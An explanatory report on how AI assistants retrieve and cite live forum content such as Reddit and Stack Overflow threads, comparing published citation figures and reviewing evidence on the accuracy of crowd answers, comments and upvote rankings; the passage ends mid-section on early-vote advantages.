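# How retrieving live forum content affects the truthfulness of AI assistant answers

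## How does live forum content get into an assistant's answer, and how often?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn how to continue a piece of writing from a very large amount of text. A model can answer a question from its training alone, which researchers call a closed-book answer. It can also fetch outside text when it receives the question and use that text to write its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval, and most assistants do it by searching the web.

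Some search results are forum content, meaning posts, comments and answers that ordinary users write in public discussions on sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, Facebook and X. Forums contain practical knowledge that nobody has put in a manual, along with guesses, jokes and outdated advice. Several studies measure the broader category of user-generated content, which also includes Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites where the public can post.

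Published estimates of how often Reddit content reaches AI assistants' answers range from zero to nearly 60%. Much of that spread comes from studies counting different things. Following a single question through the system shows what there is to count.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a Bosch dishwasher has stopped with the code E15 on its display, and the owner asks an assistant what to do.

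*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the searches behind them. Separately, they sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API, the interface other software uses to query a model.

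Live forum text can enter an answer only if the model calls a search tool before answering, and models differ widely in how often they do. Of the 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The older OpenAI model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat, which is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat itself. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, travel questions also led to searches more often than health questions did.

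If the assistant does search, it turns the question into queries, almost all under 15 words. The dishwasher question might become "Bosch dishwasher E15 fix". The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Later queries are more specific and borrow words from earlier results, so a forum comment naming a particular part can influence later queries before the assistant starts writing its answer. Some queries search a forum directly. In one analyst's traces of ChatGPT researching products, relayed by the marketing agency 97th Floor, the model drew up a shortlist from memory, searched for recent pages on each brand, and then searched Reddit separately for what people thought of the shortlist, usually going back a year or two.

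The search engine behind the assistant then returns a list of pages. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 43 per question, Grok 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. Each result has a title, a web address and sometimes a search snippet (a line or two of the page's text). The model uses this information to choose which pages to open in full, according to *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (Linehan, 2026), a study for the marketing-software firm Ahrefs.

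Forum text enters mainly through this list, either as a snippet or as a whole thread. Which one the assistant receives can determine its answer, because a thread about E15 may open with a wrong diagnosis and have the correction four replies down, outside the snippet. Which forums appear on the list depends on the assistant. Amani and colleagues found that reddit.com and youtube.com dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, ranked high for DeepSeek, and were absent from Claude's.

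Finally, the model picks out passages, combines them with what it learned in training, and writes an answer with links. It links to only 13.3% of the returned pages on ChatGPT, 19.9% on Claude, 34.1% on DeepSeek and 1.8% on Grok. The other pages may still influence the answer. The researchers split answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite. This does not prove the page was the source, since the model may have already known the fact. But a Reddit comment could supply the dishwasher advice in an answer that links only to Bosch.

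### What it means for the answer to be right

Suppose the answer tells the owner that E15 means a dead drain pump, and links to a Reddit comment with that diagnosis. This is a supported claim because the cited page backs it up, so a check of citations alone would pass the answer. But the claim is false. On Bosch machines, E15 means that water has reached the base and tripped the leak protection.

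Accuracy is the share of claims, or of whole answers, that are true. If the reply about the dishwasher makes five claims and four are true, its accuracy is 80%. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. An assistant that says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety are right, and badly overconfident if sixty are. Retrieved text can change any of these measures without changing the others. For example, five commenters repeating the drain-pump theory could make a model more confident and its answer better supported while the answer stays wrong.

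Forum text also reaches answers by an older route, through training. A model trained on years of Reddit posts may draw on old threads when it answers a question about E15. That information stops at the date when the company gathered the training data, is mixed with everything else the model learned, and comes without a thread to link to. Live text can be minutes old, and a reader who gets a link can check it. If a moderator deletes a bad comment, it disappears from later searches once the search engine's copy updates, but the deletion doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it.

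It is hard to tell from outside whether forum content reached an answer through training or through live search. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* summarises a study in which Anthony Lee compared upvote patterns on Reddit with the brands that assistants recommended, across 12 product categories. The rank correlation was 0.554, where 1 would mean identical orderings. AI Productivity takes this as a sign of Reddit's influence through training. That may be right, but a model trained only on professional reviews would also show a correlation, because Reddit users and reviewers often like the same products. A cleaner test is to put the same question to an assistant with search on and then off, as most experiments on accuracy do.

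### Three routes from the forum to the model

The simplest route is ordinary web search, where a forum thread competes with every other page for a place in the results. This route seems to be narrowing for Reddit. *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reported at the end of November that Reddit was ranking for fewer and fewer Google searches. Reddit also told shareholders that traffic from search had fallen "meaningfully" in the third quarter and was still falling in October (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). The rankings are better evidence here than the traffic, because people may also click less when an AI summary has already answered them. Reddit may close part of the route itself. It planned to begin testing a mode for logged-in users only in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its pages (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit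 Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). A crawler without a contract would not be able to reach threads behind a login.

An AI company can get forum posts directly if it has a contract with the forum. Reddit signed licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 that gave them access to its data interface, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) puts the agreements' combined worth at hundreds of millions of dollars. ChatGPT's records appear to show such a feed. Linehan found that every page ChatGPT retrieves carries an internal label for the channel it came through, and that "reddit" is one of five channels, alongside general search, news, YouTube and academic sources. She infers that pages labelled "reddit" come through the data interface, in addition to any Reddit pages that general search returns.

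The agreements still seem to be bringing in money in late 2026. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% on the year, compared with $847 million from advertising. Their future is less certain. In July, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google agreement, which it put at $60 million, because AI search was taking away its visitors. A few days later, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit", as quoted in Bell's *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (2026). Reddit announced no new agreement with its results on 30 July, and its shares fell 21% the next day. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said the company was talking to its partners. In the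 negotiations, according to The Straits Times, Reddit wants chatbots to show users when an answer draws on its posts and to send them to the site. A contract on those terms could raise Reddit's share of citations without any change in the content the models use.

Some assistants draw on one platform by design. Reddit Answers, Reddit's own search feature, retrieves only Reddit posts and comments and writes a reply from them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited it with 10,000 questions. Grok is less tied to one platform. xAI offers it inside X, where it can search users' posts, but it also searches the open web, where Reddit and YouTube lead its results. Grok linked to fewer than one page per answer on average in the donated conversations, so its users see few of these sources.

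### How often forums appear, and why the figures disagree

Most of the available figures on how often AI assistants cite forums come from marketing firms. Their customers pay to appear in AI answers, so the firms benefit when citations look important. However, their samples are far larger than any that academics have collected.

The best-known high figure, about 40% for Reddit, comes from Semrush, which sells search-marketing software. The press tends to repeat Semrush's rankings without explaining the method. For example, Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) reported that those two sites led the firm's latest list, but not how the firm had counted. A much lower set of figures comes from Profound, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers. It analysed more than 4 billion citations from August 2024 to October 2025 in collaboration with Reddit, which had a stake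 in the result. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* gives Profound's breakdown by assistant for one month in the autumn of 2025. A third firm, Promptwatch, supplied the 2026 series in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026).

Academic figures are fewer. The main one comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell study of planted text that covers deep-research agents. These assistants run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The table lists the main figures and what each one counts. AI Overviews are the summaries above Google's ordinary results, AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and Perplexity is an assistant built around web search.

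| System | Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All assistants tracked, Aug 2024 to Oct 2025 | Reddit 3.11% | citations | Profound |
| ChatGPT, Sept to Oct 2025 | Reddit 1.2% | citations | Profound, in Axios |
| Google AI Overviews, same month | Reddit 2.3% | citations | Profound, in Axios |
| Perplexity, same month | Reddit 6.3% | citations | Profound, in Axios |
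| Google AI Overviews, 2025 | Reddit 5.5% | answers | Ahrefs, in Axios |
| ChatGPT in a browser, product questions | Reddit 17% | answers | Lee, in AI Productivity |
| Google AI Mode in a browser, product questions | Reddit 44% | answers | Lee, in AI Productivity |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, developer interface | Reddit 0.4% | citations | Goyal and colleagues |
| Gemini Deep Research | user-generated content 12.1% | citations | Zhang and colleagues |
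| OpenAI Deep Research | user-generated content 0.4% | citations | Zhang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT's dedicated Reddit feed | 1.93% cited | pages retrieved through that feed | Linehan |

The biggest gap between the estimates comes from their units. Profound's 3.11% is the share of all citations that go to Reddit, while Semrush's 40% makes most sense as the share of answers with at least one Reddit citation, so the two can both be true. Profound counted 4 billion citations in 300 million answers, or about 13 per answer. At 3.11%, that is 0.41 Reddit citations per answer, so if no answer had more than one, 41% of answers would have one. This is close to Semrush's figure partly by luck, since the samples differ and some answers cite several threads.

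A sudden fall in Reddit citations in September 2025 gives a better check, because two firms reported it in different units. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, the share of sampled ChatGPT answers that cited Reddit fell from nearly 60% in early August to about 10% by mid-September. In Profound's series, Reddit's share of all ChatGPT citations fell from about 7% to about 1%. Stan Ventures' figures are roughly nine times Profound's, but both fell by about the same proportion.

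The 1.93% from Ahrefs is the share of pages retrieved through ChatGPT's dedicated Reddit feed that ChatGPT then linked to. Across the study's 1.4 million prompts to ChatGPT 5.2, the feed returned 16.2 million of the roughly 46.8 million pages retrieved, or 35%, but accounted for about 1.3% of the pages cited. Neither the 35% nor the 1.3% includes Reddit pages that arrived through general search, which the study does not separate out. 97th Floor describes a similar gap in the one conversation that the analyst could check link by link, where dozens of Reddit threads entered the model's context and the answer credited none.

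Linehan's data don't fully support her conclusion that ChatGPT uses Reddit to gauge consensus and then cites someone else. As she notes, ChatGPT probably never opened some of the pages it retrieved, and a title on a list may not affect the answer. The data do show that citations can't be used to measure exposure. Citation counts also vary widely between studies. Linehan counts about 17 cited pages per prompt, half of everything retrieved, while Amani and colleagues count four per answer, or 13%. The two probably define a citation differently, since different prompts are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

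Lee put 120 product questions to the same assistants in the browser and through their developer interfaces. In the browser, Reddit appeared in 17% of ChatGPT's answers, 20% of Perplexity's and 44% of AI Mode's. It appeared in none of the answers from the developer interfaces. Claude didn't cite Reddit in either setting, which fits Reddit's absence from Claude's search results in the donated conversations. Goyal and colleagues found nearly the same thing with two OpenAI models they compared with Reddit Answers. Only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit, even though the audit took its questions from Reddit posts. Researchers often use the developer interface because it is cheaper and easier to control, but their studies will tend to miss forum content that ordinary users get.

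Assistants, like people, use forums more for some questions than for others. For questions of the form "is X worth it?", Lee's figure rose from 44% to 71% for AI Mode and from 20% to 46% for Perplexity. In the Cornell study, which used 176 questions on topics such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants, three open-source research agents drew 17 to 23% of their retrieved pages from user-generated content. For political questions, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Mochizuki and others that puts the proportion at around 30% of citations. These last figures include Wikipedia and YouTube, so they are upper limits for forums and are not comparable with a figure for Reddit alone.

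How often an assistant cites forum content depends on the product and its version. On the same questions, Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content about thirty times as often as OpenAI Deep Research. The rate can also change abruptly within one product. Profound found that Reddit made up 1.8% of ChatGPT's citations in June 2025, about 7% shortly before a drop in September, and about 3% by late October.

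Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell again in August 2026. Promptwatch's average was 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a fall of 86%, as Axios reported. Over the same period Reddit citations fell by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, so most of the change was specific to ChatGPT. From 8 August, some 16 to 17% of ChatGPT's background queries went to a single named site, and the number of queries per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83, according to Search Engine Journal. This change in search behaviour can explain only part of the fall, because Reddit's share went from nearly 4% to about 2.5% that day and the larger drop came six days later. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, looked for a new instruction against Reddit in leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt and found none. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its data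 collection.

If the fall is real, a figure for ChatGPT from before August 2026 overstates how often its users now see a link to Reddit. The figure is much weaker evidence of how often the model still receives Reddit text, because in the Ahrefs count a feed supplied a third of the retrieved pages but very few of the links.

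## When are crowd-sourced answers reliable?

An assistant that answers from forum text depends on the people who wrote it being right. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes conditions under which a crowd is likely to be right. It applies to a group voting between two answers, one of them correct, when each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

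Suppose eleven Bosch owners vote independently on whether E15 means a leak or a dead pump, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority then has about a 75% chance of being right, which rises to 98% with 101 owners. But if each owner has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven has about a 25% chance, and adding owners lowers that chance further.

### Copying and shared mistakes

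Forum users' answers may not be independent, because users can read the replies above their own. If one of eleven owners posts a diagnosis and five others repeat it, those six votes form a majority. The crowd is then right exactly as often as the first owner, 60% of the time.

People can also make the same mistake without having read each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. Suppose three quarters of repair questions are straightforward, and each owner gets those right 70% of the time. In the other quarter, the obvious diagnosis is wrong, and each owner is right only 30% of the time. Each owner is still right 60% of the time overall, but the crowd's majority answer is right much less often than Condorcet's theorem predicts for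 independent voters with that accuracy.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Right 60% on average, a quarter of questions misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

Crowd accuracy in the last column never exceeds 75%, because a large majority is nearly always right on the straightforward questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. On a misleading question, one owner picked at random is right more often (30%) than a majority of eleven (8%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible for a similar reason, though it keeps the weaker claim that larger groups tend to decide better. A reader who sees a large, nearly unanimous thread can't tell from the agreement which kind of question it answers.

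In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). Each student answered every question five times in a row. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the rest. The researchers paid for estimates near the truth, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

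The students' first estimates, which they made alone, showed some crowd wisdom. A few students guessed far too high on the murder question, which raised the ordinary mean to 838. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, was 174. Across all six questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than the individual estimates in 77% of cases.

Once the students could see other people's answers, their estimates drew together. The error of the group's average barely changed, but the truth moved towards the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A simple identity explains how this can happen. If errors are squared distances, then:

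collective error = average individual error − diversity

Here, collective error is the error of the group's mean, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from that mean. Say the truth is 180 and three people guess 100, 150 and 230, for a mean of 160. After comparing notes, they guess 150, 160 and 170. All three are now closer to the truth, but the mean is still 160, so the collective error hasn't changed, and the truth lies outside their range. Someone who reads a single comment may therefore benefit if the commenters have read each other's answers, but a reader who counts the agreeing comments as separate evidence will be too sure of a wrong answer.

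*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) disputes how general this result is, citing earlier work in which people's estimates improved after they saw statistics or arguments from the rest of the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that social influence can help or hurt accuracy, depending on the initial estimates. If a few wild guesses skewed those estimates, groups did better when some members had more influence than others, since this kept the wild guesses from distorting the average. If the estimates were spread more evenly, equal influence worked better.

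All of these experiments used numerical estimates. Most forum questions get answers that can't be averaged, such as "leak" and "pump". The benefit that Almaatouq and colleagues found therefore probably doesn't extend to most threads, though the false impression of agreement probably does.

### Programming answers and the comments under them

Programming should be one of the best subjects for a forum because readers can run the code, but an answer that once worked can stop working when software changes. For *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched the site's 2017 archive for answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They found 52,177, and a manual check suggested that about three quarters were out of date. For 58.4% of the answers, the comment came within 24 hours of posting, so the answer was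 probably already obsolete when it was posted. In a sample of 669 answers confirmed as outdated, users later updated only 20.5%, after about four months on average.

The 58.4% is a share of only the answers that users flagged as outdated, and users are most likely to flag an answer while the question is new and the asker is still waiting. The count leaves out any answer that became outdated after five years without anyone noticing. The figure also doesn't mean that most answers on the site are outdated. Even for Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers and the worst-affected topic, users had flagged only 0.36% of answers.

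Zhang and colleagues also measured staleness without relying on complaints, by checking every answer that mentioned an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet protocols. In half of these answers (10,793 of 21,591), newer documents had replaced the RFCs, and users had updated only 611 of those answers. Some of the outdated answers' advice will still be correct, so the true share of stale answers on the site probably lies well between half and the 0.36% based on complaints.

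In the manual sample, 63.8% of outdated answers still worked for people with older software. For example, an answer that a comment flags as obsolete in version 3 of the web framework Rails may be what someone with a version 2 site needs. An assistant that doesn't know the user's version can't tell whether the answer will work for them.

The correct answer is often already on the page, in a comment. In 44.8% of cases, a comment gave a working solution as well as the complaint, but a solution can stay in the comments for years before anyone updates the answer. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) describes a Python answer from January 2011 that used the "compiler" module. In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 had deprecated the module and named the replacement, but the answer didn't change until September 2022. Stack Overflow also shows only five comments under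 an answer by default, so people may never see a late correction.

Estimates of how often comments lead to a fix vary a lot. Shanto and colleagues cite a figure of about 5%. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about two-thirds of the comments that called for a change were addressed. Some of the gap may come from what each study counts as a call for change, since most comments are thanks or requests for clarification. For outdated answers, the 20.5% from Zhang and colleagues is the most useful figure because they checked each case by hand.

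Many of the neglected comments seem to be right. In *Towards Better Answers*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn 50 of them into edits and submitted these to Stack Overflow, whose maintainers accepted 21. Popular answers can have lasting flaws too. In one of their examples, a Java snippet with more than 1,000 votes had used a poorly suited data structure for over eight years. In another, the code looped forever for anyone with more than 100 items to list, and no reader pointed this out for 11 months.

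Both snippets lasted because they ran correctly for most people who tried them. Security flaws are even harder to catch by running the code, because an insecure login page looks the same as a secure one when its developer tests it. An assistant that fetches the answer without the comments misses the warning about the flaw.

### Health advice against an expert standard

Several studies have compared health advice on forums with an expert standard. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collected 300 Reddit posts in which someone had uploaded a photo of a skin problem and asked what it was. Three dermatologists made their own diagnoses, and the researchers compared these with the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis.

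In *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (2018), Farrell, a librarian, checked the advice in six months of posts from two parenting forums, BabyCenter and What to Expect, against clinical reference works. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), Cole, Watkins and Kleine asked eight doctors and nine lay people to rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The ratings ran from 5 (best) to 25 (worst).

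| Forum and study | Sample | Standard | Good | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Reddit skin forums, Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | 300 top comments with a diagnosis | three dermatologists | 69% matched at least one | 31% matched none |
| BabyCenter, Farrell | 74 replies with advice | clinical reference works | 54.1% supported | 16.2% refuted |
| What to Expect, Farrell | 337 replies with advice | clinical reference works | 47.2% supported | 6.3% refuted |
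| Diabetes forum, cited by Farrell | advice on type 2 diabetes | best-practice guidelines | 74% in full agreement | 9% inaccurate or potentially misleading |
| Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient, Cole and colleagues | 78 ratings of 25 threads | doctors and lay raters | 81% scored 15 or better | 4% scored 21 or worse |

The share of bad advice runs from 4% to 31%, but the standards for judging it differ so much that the range is little help in deciding which forum is best. Farrell's low figures leave out about a quarter of the advice, on which the reference works had no evidence either way, often because it concerned natural remedies. Of the advice that the evidence could settle, 23% was wrong on BabyCenter and 12% on What to Expect, counting partly refuted advice as wrong. Farrell concludes that the forums are not a major source of misinformation. That seems fair as a judgement about harm, but these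 error rates are high for someone who wants to rely on a particular reply.

Diagnosing a rash from a photo is hard for anyone, and the three dermatologists agreed with each other on only 52.3% of the posts. Bad photos may therefore account for some of the 31%. But the comparison favored Reddit, because a comment passed if it matched any one of the three dermatologists, and they could see the comment when they made their own diagnosis. The dermatologists would have sent the patient to a dermatology clinic in 88.6% of their assessments, so the best reply to most of these posts was probably advice to see a dermatologist.

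Reliability also varied with the illness. Of the 20 worst ratings in the study by Cole and colleagues, 17 were for chickenpox threads. One possible but untested reason is that people live with diabetes or HIV for years and may stay on a forum to help others, while a parent whose child has chickenpox has little reason to stay once the child recovers.

On a thread asking whether a rash was chickenpox, four doctors gave an average score of 18, while three lay people gave a much better score of 12 (lower is better). This is only one thread, but lay readers like these are the people who vote on comments. Farrell also cites research on Mumsnet in which people tended to trust information if several others had given similar replies. The Zurich experiment is a reason not to trust information on that basis.

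The most recent study, *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* (Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It sorted the advice in the top comments on 1,065 posts from Reddit's r/mentalhealth into types and compared these with clinical guidelines. Most types matched, and about a third of the advice was to seek professional help. Advice in a crisis was weaker and sometimes lacked the urgency the guidelines call for.

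The researchers matched types of advice rather than individual comments, so the result doesn't give an error rate. A comment with bad advice about medication could still fall under a matching type, because guidelines recommend medication for some patients. The result suggests that the top comments mostly give sensible general advice, which is easier than making a correct diagnosis.

### Moderators and verified experts

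Some forums try to improve answers by verifying experts. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* describes one example, r/AskDocs, where moderators verify health professionals but anyone can reply. There is little evidence that answers there are better than on an open forum, though it seems natural to expect them to be.

Half of the posts in the dermatology study came from r/DermatologyQuestions, which has about 22,000 members and marks verified medical professionals, and half came from r/SkinCareAddiction, a general forum with 1.5 million members. The dermatologists rated the top comments' accuracy at 3.32 out of 5 on the first and 3.25 on the second, a difference well within the margin of error. The ratings in Cole and colleagues don't favour the specialist site, Patient, either. On their scale, where lower is better, Patient's diabetes threads averaged about 12, against 8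 for Reddit's, and its HIV threads averaged 12.5, against 10.6. These averages are based on a few threads each, and neither study was designed to test moderation.

The difference may be small partly because few experts take part and moderators often don't try to judge accuracy. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues mention one verified dermatologist on r/DermatologyQuestions. Under the rules of the two skin forums, users should report harmful advice, although "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported", so honest mistakes can stay up. On r/mentalhealth, the moderators are volunteers without a clinical role, and nobody reviews advice before it appears.

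Verification may still help someone who can see the badge and prefers the verified reply to the most upvoted one. An assistant can do the same only if it receives the badge along with the text.

### Signs of a reliable answer

The best sign that an answer is reliable is that people can test it themselves. If a fix for a frozen laptop doesn't work, the owner knows within minutes and can say so in the thread. Zhang and colleagues found that on Stack Overflow, the people who had asked the question were more likely than others to report error messages, probably because they had just run the code. Most health advice isn't tested this way. For example, a mild rash may clear up whatever a commenter recommends, and people then credit the remedy.

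It also helps if many informed people see the answer, including people who weren't part of the original discussion. These outsiders spotted 38.2% of the outdated Stack Overflow answers, while the answers' own authors spotted 24.3%. A topic's size alone may not be enough, though, since answers were flagged as outdated at about the same rate in large and small topics. That rate is hard to interpret, because a busy topic might have fewer outdated answers but more people to flag them.

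An answer that its author has edited in response to comments is more likely to be reliable than one with five objections underneath, because readers can miss a correction that isn't in the answer itself. Answers are also less reliable when the facts change quickly. Advice on loosening a rusted bolt can stay correct for decades, while the menu that resets a phone may move with the next update. Node.js, Android and the iPhone programming language Objective-C all changed quickly and had some of the highest rates of flagged answers. During breaking news, an answer can go out of date within an hour.

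All of this applies to questions with a correct answer, the only kind the jury theorem covers. Many people go to forums to hear about other people's experiences instead. A parent who asks what the weeks after a child's brain surgery were like wants to hear from other parents, who are unlikely to be wrong about how their own child's recovery went. A forum may be the best source for this. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found no obvious misinformation in Reddit discussions of this kind. Commenters often answered from their own experience and noted that other people's might differ.

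The risk with these questions is that people who had problems, such as families whose child had a difficult recovery or owners of broken dishwashers, have more reason to post than people who didn't. If twenty parents write that a drug left their child exhausted, another parent can learn what exhaustion on that drug can be like, but not how often it happens. An assistant that reads those comments and answers that the drug "usually causes exhaustion" may be wrong even if every comment is true.

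## Do upvotes pick out the correct answers?

On Reddit's skin forums, the most upvoted diagnosis matched at least one dermatologist's for 69% of posts. The researchers didn't check comments with fewer upvotes, which may have matched just as often, so the result doesn't show that voting helped.

### What a vote can express

A comment's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, measures how much voters approve of it. If someone asks about a dishwasher that shows E15, one reader may upvote a reply because it fixed the machine, while others may upvote it because it sounds right, matches what they already believed, or is funny. The score reflects correctness only if voters know which replies are correct and vote on that basis.

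Sites also differ in who can vote. Any registered Reddit user can vote without penalty. Stack Overflow requires 15 reputation points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote, and users earn those points mainly when others upvote their posts, so its voters have at least shown some knowledge of programming. But a downvote there lowers the voter's own reputation, so people may leave alone a poor answer that they would have voted down on Reddit.

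Besides upvotes, Stack Overflow has a green "accepted" mark, which only the person who asked the question can give. The mark means that the answer worked for the asker, according to the site's own explanation, quoted in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). The asker may never come back to move the mark if a better answer arrives later.

### How a site turns votes into an order

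The simplest method is to sort by score (upvotes minus downvotes), as Stack Overflow does. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) shows that this can rank an item above one that a larger share of voters liked. An item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes (55% positive) has a score of 1,000, while one with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes (60% positive) has a score of 200. Sorting by the share of upvotes can rank items with few votes too highly, because a comment with one upvote and no downvotes gets 100%.

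Miller's solution is a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample and estimates the lowest approval rate that is still plausible given that sample. If p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is (usually 1.96), then:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 upvotes out of 10, this is (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384, or about 0.60. For 90 out of 100, it is about 0.83. Both comments have a 90% approval rate, but the second ranks higher because a rate based on 100 votes is less affected by chance.

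| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.83 |

Reddit adopted this formula in 2009 for the comment order it calls "best". It can rank a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, even though the second has a higher score. Stack Overflow kept sorting by plain score because, according to its post *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), it had fewer votes and fewer downvotes than Reddit, and users might be confused to see a lower score above a higher one.

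Reddit's "hot" order also depends on age. According to MIT's notes on an open-source version of Reddit's code, an item needs ten times the score to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later, so an excellent old post can rank below a mediocre new one.

The Wilson formula corrects for small samples, but it estimates only what share of readers would approve of a comment. If most readers believe the mistaken drain-pump theory, more votes only make it more certain that they approve of it. The formula also treats votes as independent, although voters can often see the score before they vote.

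### What one early vote can do

In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the influence of earlier votes on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The 101,281 comments in the experiment received more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings, according to UPI (2013). Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the added vote and not from the quality of the comments.

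MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with an extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and that the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. A random downvote led to more downvotes, but also to even more upvotes from people who seemed to think it unfair, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the extra upvote seemed to make the same kinds of people vote more favourably, rather than attract a different kind of voter.

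Upvotes led to more upvotes for comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not for comments on IT, economics or general news. This problem may therefore affect technical questions less, although a comment on an IT news story is not the same as an answer to a programming question.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. A program cast one random vote within an hour, and the researchers recorded the score four days later, excluding that vote. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%.

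The results for comments were nearly the reverse of those in the 2013 experiment. A downvote cut the average score by 37.4%. An upvote didn't clearly raise it, though some of the paper's other statistical tests did find a gain. Sorting likely explains the difference from the earlier site, which ordered comments by time, whereas Reddit orders them by votes. A downvoted comment on Reddit moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct an undeserved vote. One hasty reader could lower the only correct reply about E15 in this way.

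### Early answers and overlooked ones

An answer posted in the first ten minutes also has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses Stack Overflow answers as data on human judgement, treats this as a distortion to correct for, because earlier answers gain votes and acceptance "mechanically". The head start grows because answers with more votes appear higher up, where more people read them. When Glenski and Weninger ran their experiment, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, even on posts with thousands.

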